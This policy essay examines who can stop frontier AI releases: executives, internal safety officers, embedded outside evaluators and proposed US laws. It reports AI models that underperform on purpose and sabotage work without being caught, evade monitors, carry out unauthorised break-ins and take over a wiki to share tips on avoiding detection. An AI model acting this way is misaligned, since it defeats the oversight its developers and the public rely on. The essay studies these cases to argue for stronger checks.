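OpenAI still reported large costs and delays to its research from the pause, and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a further step, in which Astra models had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and then went through a period of restricted use. This is closer to a decision gate for internal use than the monitoring rules OpenAI introduced after the July break-ins.

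The evidence behind the release was mixed. In tests modelled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into forbidden targets 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But Astra was better at hiding misbehaviour from OpenAI's monitors. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI added to the system card a longer account of the limits of its alignment tests, including how the break-in test related to Astra's training.

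Under the framework, Altman or a person he had designated had to weigh all this and accept the remaining risk, but none of the three announcements names who did. They also don't mention what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the board's committee reviewed the decision. It is unclear who was doing the preparatory work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI insists that the team remains. Everyone involved may have done their job well, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone objected.

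### Four tests of a power to refuse

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to state publicly who inside it can stop a system. They would accept an answer only if it contained all of the following:

- the name of the person who owns the decision, and not just a title or a committee
- the date on which the arrangement takes effect
- a number that someone else can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
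- a stop that someone has used, or has tested under independent observation, or else an admission that neither has happened

Here is how the three companies' arrangements compare:

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Two job titles | The chief executive or an unnamed designee | Councils |
| Date | 8 July 2026 | 15 April 2025, with a revision promised | February 2025, since revised |
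| Number | No public count of challenged or changed decisions required | The same | The same |
| Stop used or tested | Withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 | Paused some training and some work on Astra in summer 2026 | No example in the framework |

OpenAI loses marks on the first test because its chief executive can pass the decision to someone else, and the public does not know whether he did so for Astra.

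In November, OpenAI said it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞. That speed is useful once somebody has decided to stop, but the figure doesn't show whether an employee's objection can lead to that decision.

The last test has a gap. A chief executive who personally owned every decision, published the figures and occasionally paused a model would pass all four, even if nobody could refuse him. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's pause in August might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability. The pause is good evidence that the company can stop itself, but much weaker evidence that anyone there can stop Altman. A developer should therefore also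 have to disclose whether anyone has ever held up a release that the chief executive wanted.

### Designing the role

A time-limited hold is a reasonable compromise between advice, which an executive can ignore with little consequence, and a permanent veto, which lets one overcautious reviewer block a useful system. A safety officer could stop a release for two weeks, after which a board committee would have to decide. If a three-month delay costs $10 billion, as in the earlier example, a two-week hold costs about $1.6 billion. It is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $10 trillion accident by more than about 1 in 6,400. The time limit would also address OpenAI's worry about filibusters, because the decision would pass to the committee after two weeks even if advisers were still undecided.

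Rosenbacke and colleagues point to rocket launches, where the launch director asks every station in turn and a single "no-go" stops the countdown. This spares people from having to volunteer an objection. If OpenAI had held a similar poll before it resumed testing in July, the team that had noticed the agents' message board would have had an obvious moment to explain what it meant.

Reviewers should not lose money or a promotion for challenging a deployment. This is hard to arrange in companies that pay their staff partly in shares. A reviewer who owns $5 million in shares loses $500,000 if a refusal lowers the price by 10%. A company could pay its reviewers only in cash and let a board committee appoint them, set their salaries and decide whether to dismiss them. It could also appoint them for several years. OpenAI appoints its advisers for only one year, so an adviser who annoys the chief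 executive may be gone within months.

Outsiders such as Anthropic's trustees are more independent, but they know only what others tell them. Anthropic partly makes up for this by sending them the staff's criticisms along with the Risk Report. It could do better by sending both before the decision.

Employees who are not official reviewers need protection too. Toyota lets any production line worker pull a cord to stop the line, and nobody may punish them for it. Anthropic lets its staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. At least one board member must be able to receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also shows the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, which makes it harder to leave out awkward information. Before July 2026, it had promised to show the full report to all staff with regular clearance.

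OpenAI's employees can raise concerns under a separate policy and ask for a summary of test results and the advisers' recommendations. The company has some trust to rebuild with them, because until 2024 it asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

An executive who overrides a warning should have to write down why before acting. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the company could still reverse the step. They would later judge the decision by what people knew at the time, not by how it turned out. Executives judged by outcomes might behave like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients.

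Written warnings can end up in court, so company lawyers may encourage staff to raise concerns only in conversation. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish only a summary of the warnings and have an independent supervisor hold the objectors' names. That protects the objectors but does not remove the legal risk. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by treating a missing record more severely than a record of honest disagreement.

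### Why companies want to keep the decision

Some in the industry reply that the real work is engineering, which has to happen inside the companies, and that outsiders should ask questions as financial auditors do. On this view, outside rules would be slower and less well informed. Anthropic's experience gives the argument some support. It found lists of required controls "overly rigid", and its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, though the board is closer to the work than a regulator would be.

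The Astra case also supports the companies' argument that they can act quickly. OpenAI announced its first pauses the day after it concluded that the model might be Critical. No government agency could have reacted so fast to results that only OpenAI had. But in May OpenAI also had information about its agents' behaviour that nobody outside the company had, and it failed to act on it. Access to the evidence helps only if the people who understand it can reach someone willing to stop.

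Speed matters much more for stopping a system than for restarting it. Someone inside the company must be able to stop a dangerous test within minutes. A decision to resume or release is rarely that urgent, and it is when the developer has the most to gain from reading the evidence favourably. Four weeks passed between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the release, which was enough time for someone outside the company to review at least the main arguments. A sensible division of authority would let insiders stop a system on their own but require independent agreement before they restart it.

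Another weakness of internal refusal is that it binds only one company, however the job is defined. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Since February 2026 it has treated its strictest standards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot promise to follow alone. The company commits to delaying a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if they have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Otherwise, it promises only to seriously consider a pause.

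Under its framework, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must acknowledge this publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. A safety officer at either company could therefore make a sound case for refusing and still be told that refusing would only let a less careful company take the lead. Even Anthropic, whose framework was graded highest of the 12, concludes in its policy that third parties overseeing all the relevant developers would probably be the best judges of whether a safety argument is good enough.

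## Letting outside evaluators check the company's case

Anthropic's published reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive thinks they are not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A company could run 20 tests and publish only the 18 reassuring ones without writing anything false. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026), who grades companies on their documentation, took the remark as a concession that a long report may still be incomplete.

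Omissions of this kind do happen. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that OpenAI did not disclose an episode before the Hugging Face attack in which its agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to share tips on avoiding detection. The public learned of this from outside researchers.

### What different evaluators can see

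Outsiders can check a company's case in four main ways, which differ mostly in how much the company lets them see.

| Form of checking | What the evaluator sees | What it can publish | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests through the public interface | The answers of a model already on sale | Almost anything | Nothing |
| Early access | An unreleased version, sometimes without its safeguards | Whatever the contract allows | Nothing, though the developer may choose to wait |
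| Document audit | The company's written case and the internal papers it hands over | A verdict on the argument, without the secrets | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluation | Internal systems, training records and staff, within agreed limits | Its own report, usually after the company has asked for cuts | Nothing directly, though it may be able to complain to the board |

Tests run through the public interface are the hardest for a company to influence, because anyone with an account can repeat them. But they come too late to affect the release, and they reveal nothing about how the company uses the model internally.

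Early access lets outsiders test a model in time for the release decision, but not for decisions made earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Even with early access, testers usually work through an API, which lets them send the model requests and read its answers. A survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, listed publishing arrangements ranging from publication without the company's approval to a report that the company reviews, cuts and publishes itself.

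In a document audit, the evaluator judges whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR examined that argument using unpublished material from Anthropic, and reviewed it again after seeing Anthropic's planned changes. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This was a criticism of the argument, not a finding that the risk was high. Few readers could have made that criticism from the public version alone. The auditor still has to trust that the company has provided the relevant documents and answered questions honestly.

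An embedded evaluator needs less of that trust because it works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The second attempt was the investigation of the July break-ins at OpenAI, for which the investigators had six days on site. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

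### The promises of September 2026

In his 12 September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. According to Nolan, they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI the same day.

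Anthropic has since begun to carry out its promise. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture are also serving as evaluators. The main exception is for sensitive information. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. This exception can be large. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

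OpenAI moved more slowly and set narrower terms. On 22 September it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that these include time for OpenAI to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
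|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
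| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes one protection that lets Apollo tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

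Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a more serious restriction. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full report. If Transluce found behaviour like that of the unreleased model behind the July break-ins, it could therefore tell the committee but not the public.

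Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but considers Altman's promise unmet, which is correct on the published terms.

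OpenAI does have legitimate reasons for caution. An evaluator with unrestricted access will come across trade secrets unrelated to its task, and might later work for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take off site and requiring a waiting period before they join a rival. Within those limits, they would give evaluators whatever they ask for unless the company gives them a specific reason for refusing. They also want evaluation to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every three months. A six-week visit falls well short, because a company can change its models and monitoring completely in the months that follow.

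### Who pays and who chooses

An evaluator with excellent access may still go easy on a company that can decide not to invite it back. Credit rating agencies offer a good test of how much this matters because they switched from charging investors to charging the companies whose bonds they rated. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. In a 2012 study, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged the companies, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated among bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit, where the agency had the most to gain from being generous.

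The pressure is easy to put into numbers. Let f be the evaluator's yearly fee, n the number of years it expects to keep the client, and r the chance that a bad finding would lose it the client. Let d be the chance that someone later exposes a lenient finding, and P the penalty if they do. Honesty pays if

d × P > r × n × f.

If an evaluator earns $5 million a year from a client over ten years, and an honest bad finding carries a 40% chance of losing that client, the finding costs the evaluator an expected $20 million in fees. If only 5% of lenient findings ever come to light, the penalty for one would have to exceed $400 million to deter them, which would bankrupt most evaluators. It is more practical to reduce the chance of losing the client by taking the choice of evaluator away from the company, or to catch more lenient findings by having someone repeat a share of the checks.

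Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested changes to how auditors are chosen and paid in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants themselves cut their pollution.

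The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody knows which of them had the largest effect. Pollution is also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a model might deceive its makers. But parts of an AI evaluation can be rechecked in the same way, such as whether a monitor catches planted examples of bad behaviour.

None of the current arrangements for embedded evaluators comes close to the Gujarat system. Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own evaluators, and OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce employees who come on site. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing, equipment and desk space, but it still depends on OpenAI in another way. The two organisations intend to agree on a broader assessment in early 2027, so Transluce will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's consent for the second. Transluce has promised to disclose which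 access requests OpenAI refuses, which gives readers some way to judge whether the relationship has affected the work.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. Enron's auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, had other business of this kind. In 2000 it earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services to the company, which collapsed the following year after years of false accounts.

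Accenture appears to fail that condition. In December 2025 it set up a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to large companies. On the day the Forum's letter appeared, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Evaluation badly needs money on that scale, and few non-profits could raise it. But a firm that earns money when its customers adopt Claude has a reason not to find that Claude is dangerous. Anthropic seems to understand the general problem. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's legislative proposals would require an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, and would have evaluators rated and assigned, to prevent "evaluator shopping".

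Evaluators who work inside a company for a long time can lose some of their judgement, even if the company doesn't pay them. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside large banks as a precedent. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its own supervision. Beim found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and one person he interviewed had seen this happen within three weeks of starting work. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, but they would leave just as they came to know the systems well.

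### Regulatory markets

The evaluators' dependence on their clients has led some researchers to propose that governments should license evaluators and inspect their work. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the best-known version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It would work as follows:

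1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits.
3. Every AI developer must buy the services of one of them and may switch to another.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, inspects its clients and can penalise them.
5. The government measures the results and takes away the licence of any regulator whose clients do badly.

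Private regulators could pay engineers more than a government agency can, and could change their methods within weeks when a new kind of model appears. They would also have a commercial reason to invent cheaper and better tests. If a government wrote the technical rules itself, they might be out of date before they took effect.

Developers may choose the most lenient regulator, and credit ratings again give some grounds for this worry. A 2011 study by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, won business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting which companies would default. Hadfield and Clark propose that private regulators compete only on cost and efficiency, while the government sets the required quality. They accept in *Regulatory Markets* that this works only if the government has the expertise to judge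 results and the threat of losing a licence is realistic.

That answer is convincing for harms that happen often. If one regulator's clients have twice as many car crashes as another's, the government will soon notice. The answer is much weaker for catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and a lax one allows 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% under the strict regulator and 90% under the lax one, so a clean record barely helps the government tell them apart. The government would have to inspect the regulators' work directly, for instance by giving them models with hidden flaws and withdrawing licences from regulators that miss the flaws.

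How the government rewards private regulators matters too. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model in which developers and regulators copy the most successful strategies. Paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour works badly. Strong scrutiny makes developers behave well, so the rewards disappear and regulators stop investing in better methods. The paper recommends paying regulators regularly and withholding the money if they miss something they should have found.

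The United States already has a system like this for company accounts. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register and inspect private auditors. In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Even so, two decades of inspection have not made private auditors reliable, though without inspection nobody would know how often they fall short. Arthur Andersen's collapse left only four large accounting firms, so it is hard to ban any of them. AI evaluation has even fewer experienced organisations, and one of them, METR, already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

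A later proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), would make the system voluntary and give participating developers some protection from lawsuits over misuse by their customers. Because much of the expertise would come from the AI industry, it suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting the proportion who have worked in the industry. These are sensible rules for any evaluator, licensed or not. The protection from lawsuits is riskier, because a developer that found a lenient regulator would also face less pressure from the courts.

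### Warning without the power to stop

Most outside evaluators can warn a company but cannot stop it from deploying a model. METR could say that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, but Anthropic did not have to restrict a model as a result. Transluce cannot halt an OpenAI release itself, but it can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, which has that power. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not affect real decisions.

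A public warning can still influence a company's decision if it arrives in time, because the company may not want to release a model on the day a respected evaluator calls it unsafe. OpenAI's principle of allowing time for repairs before evaluators publish their findings could remove that pressure. The delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but if it outlasts the company's decision, the public will hear the objection only after release. Evaluators could avoid this by publishing their objection immediately and adding the sensitive details later.

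Charnock and colleagues propose that a company make one senior employee responsible for responding to the evaluators, send serious unresolved concerns to the board, and publish what it will do about each recommendation. If those steps fail, they think the evaluators should be able to go to a government body. These measures would make a warning harder to ignore, but the company could still go ahead after explaining its decision.

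A company could go further by agreeing in advance that a written objection from an embedded evaluator stops a release for two weeks, as an internal safety officer's objection might, and that the board must then decide whether to release the system. If the evaluator was wrong, a hold would only delay a safe system, while a veto would block it. But the company could cancel the agreement when it became inconvenient. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether an industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was leading the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal.

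A law could make the power last. Listed companies in the United States have to file audited accounts, so an auditor who refuses to sign causes immediate trouble. Illinois will require yearly audits of large AI developers from 2028, but it will not make these audits a condition for releasing a particular model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to cover embedded evaluators as well. The strongest existing example is in American slaughterhouses, where meat cannot go on sale without a federal inspector's approval and the inspector can halt the production line. These inspectors work for the government, and the slaughterhouse cannot replace them with more lenient ones.

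## Giving a government body the power to block a release

No American law gives officials the authority over AI models that federal inspectors have over slaughterhouses. In 2026 the Trump administration influenced releases through Executive Order 14409 and an export-control directive, but Congress has never required developers to get approval for frontier models.

### What the law requires now

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties (TechBriefly, 2025) but cannot use it to stop a release. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that legislating too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people unprotected. California therefore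 lets companies design their own safety practices, gives officials some means to check them, and collects evidence for later laws.

The penalties are small, with a maximum fine of $1 million for a violation. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) put Anthropic's revenue at a yearly rate of $65 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, so nobody can stop a release under the final law. That law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. In 2024, California's legislature passed a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe,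 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 does not let its auditors block a release either.

The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's most serious risks. It doesn't need approval before release, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue, which is almost $2 billion for a company with $65 billion in revenue.

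Among these jurisdictions, only China requires developers to get official approval before release. Since August 2023, any company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials test models before launch and can refuse or delay registration. They had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. China designed the system mainly to control what models tell the public, and the tests are mostly about content. Under a 2024 technical standard, for example, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. The standard covers hacking and loss of control in much less depth. The rules also exempt models that a company uses only internally.

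### The American proposals

OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. American politicians then turned against strict rules and settled on published safety frameworks, but the idea of licensing returned in 2026.

In June, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Developers would have to submit their most powerful models to outside tests, and the government could block or reverse a release. Amodei had previously supported only transparency laws, because in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. He now considers four dangers clear enough to regulate: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He thinks even stricter rules may become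 necessary if AI begins to threaten humanity as a whole.

By December, members of Congress had put forward three major bills, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the only one with a Republican backer.

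The FRONTIER entries below describe the July version, as summarized in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Trahan's November revision dropped a clause that would have overridden state laws. Dashes mark points that Hashim and colleagues' comparison does not cover.

| | Amodei's plan | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the government can act | Before release or afterwards | In an emergency, at any stage from development onwards | Before release, by withholding approval | Before release, and in an emergency |
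| Models covered | Those above a computing threshold | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations; the biggest spenders have extra duties | Advanced models | Frontier models |
| Who tests | A government agency or authorised private bodies | Licensed private bodies | Private bodies | Government evaluators inside the company, before internal or external use |
| Who has to prove what | Models must meet safety standards, but the government must find an unacceptable risk | The Commerce Secretary must justify an order | The developer must earn approval | The developer must meet government standards |
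| Time limits | None given | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days | – | Most rules start only after 18 months |
| Appeal | None given | A hearing, then the federal courts | – | "Due process" promised |
| Protection against favouritism | Power limited to four dangers; further safeguards requested | Written reasons; reports to Congress | – | – |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the bills. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the plan as a minimum that states could exceed. Its main weakness is that most of the rules would not apply for 18 months. Only the emergency power would start almost at once. If time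 horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR found in November, they would grow 32-fold during the 18 months.

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, is narrower than Amodei's essay. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft would also override some state laws and let developers pay their evaluators. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflected what the company had been advocating since June. Hashim argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the bill is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The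 word "imminent" supports that criticism, since the essay's test was only whether a model's risks were unacceptable.

### Approval before release or recall after it

An approval rule delays every model it covers, whereas a recall power would affect few safe models. If a three-month delay costs $10 billion, as in the earlier example, a one-month review costs about $3.3 billion. Suppose reviewers would catch half the dangerous models. If a dangerous model would do $10 trillion of damage, the review is worthwhile when more than about one model in 1,500 is dangerous. If the damage could not exceed $100 billion, the review is worthwhile only when more than one in 15 is. Approval therefore makes sense for a model with a new and dangerous ability, but not for a minor update to a model already on sale.

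The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would rely only on recalling systems after release. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Recall would work for a hosted model whose faults appear gradually, but not for a model with open weights or an attack that nobody noticed in time.

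A law could combine prior approval with a power of recall. Developers would need approval to publish the weights of a highly capable model, or to deploy the first model that crosses a new danger threshold. They could release everything else without waiting, but the government body could recall it later.

### Which models need approval

FRONTIER combines a computing threshold with a financial one. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations could receive an emergency order, but only those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years would need a private verifier. A company that spent $9 billion on an equally dangerous model would not need one. A better rule would use both thresholds only as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues recommend for computing, and use test results to decide which models need approval.

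The definition of harm can also leave gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that California's and New York's laws count only deaths or damage from a single incident. FRONTIER has the same restriction. If criminals used a model for 10,000 separate break-ins that cost $1 million each, they would do $10 billion of damage without any one incident reaching the $1 billion threshold.

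### The burden of proof in the bills

When the evidence is inconclusive, a developer may go ahead under FRONTIER but must wait under MONITOR. For example, OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for hacking ability, but it could have argued that its safeguards prevented any imminent catastrophe. The Commerce Secretary would have had to show otherwise to block the release under FRONTIER, while MONITOR would have required OpenAI to get approval first.

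FRONTIER softens this with two levels of proof. The Secretary can issue a 45-day provisional order on a preliminary finding, but a 90-day final order requires a full written finding. Each renewal requires a new finding. This is a reasonable way to handle an emergency because officials can act on suspicion, but not indefinitely. It works less well for a danger that nobody can confirm or rule out, such as a model that may be hiding its intentions. The government would have to prove the same uncertain case every three months, and the developer would have little reason to produce better evidence.

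The bill also asks private verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To do this, they would have to put values on lives and future growth, and economists and philosophers disagree widely about those values. Congress would do better to set those values itself and leave the measurements to the verifiers.

### Deadlines and appeals

A regulator without a deadline can block a model by doing nothing, but a deadline is dangerous if missing it counts as approval. Under American law in 1960, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the sedative thalidomide for the FDA, had to keep declaring the application incomplete to restart the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, nearly all of them in other countries. In 1962 Congress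 changed the law so that companies needed explicit approval.

Deadlines can also make reviewers careless. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their data. An AI regulator could have 30 days to decide, with one extension if it published its reasons. If it still missed the deadline, the rules could let the developer release a hosted model, which the regulator could recall, but not open weights.

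Developers also need a way to appeal. FRONTIER gives them a fast administrative hearing and then access to a federal court in Washington. Judges can check whether officials followed the law and gave reasons, but they are poorly placed to decide whether a jailbreak is serious. A 90-day order may also expire before a court rules on it. A small panel of technical experts could hear the evidence first, and judges could then review its written findings. The law should also specify whether an order stays in force during an appeal, and should keep it in force if the developer could never take the model back once released.

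Penalties need to be large enough that nobody would rather pay them than comply. FRONTIER would impose fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation of an emergency order, which is less than 6% of Anthropic's daily revenue. The bill would also make wilful violations a crime, which is likely to worry executives more.

### Staff and money

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an approval requirement would have force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

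Company fees could fund such a body, as they partly fund the FDA. They cover about two-thirds of the FDA's budget for regulating human drugs, and in 2026 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. If five AI developers each submitted four models a year at that price, the fees would total about $94 million. But an agency that depends on application fees has some reason to keep its applicants happy. A fixed yearly levy on large developers would raise the same money regardless of how many models they submitted. The summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no source of funding.

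### Protection against political favouritism

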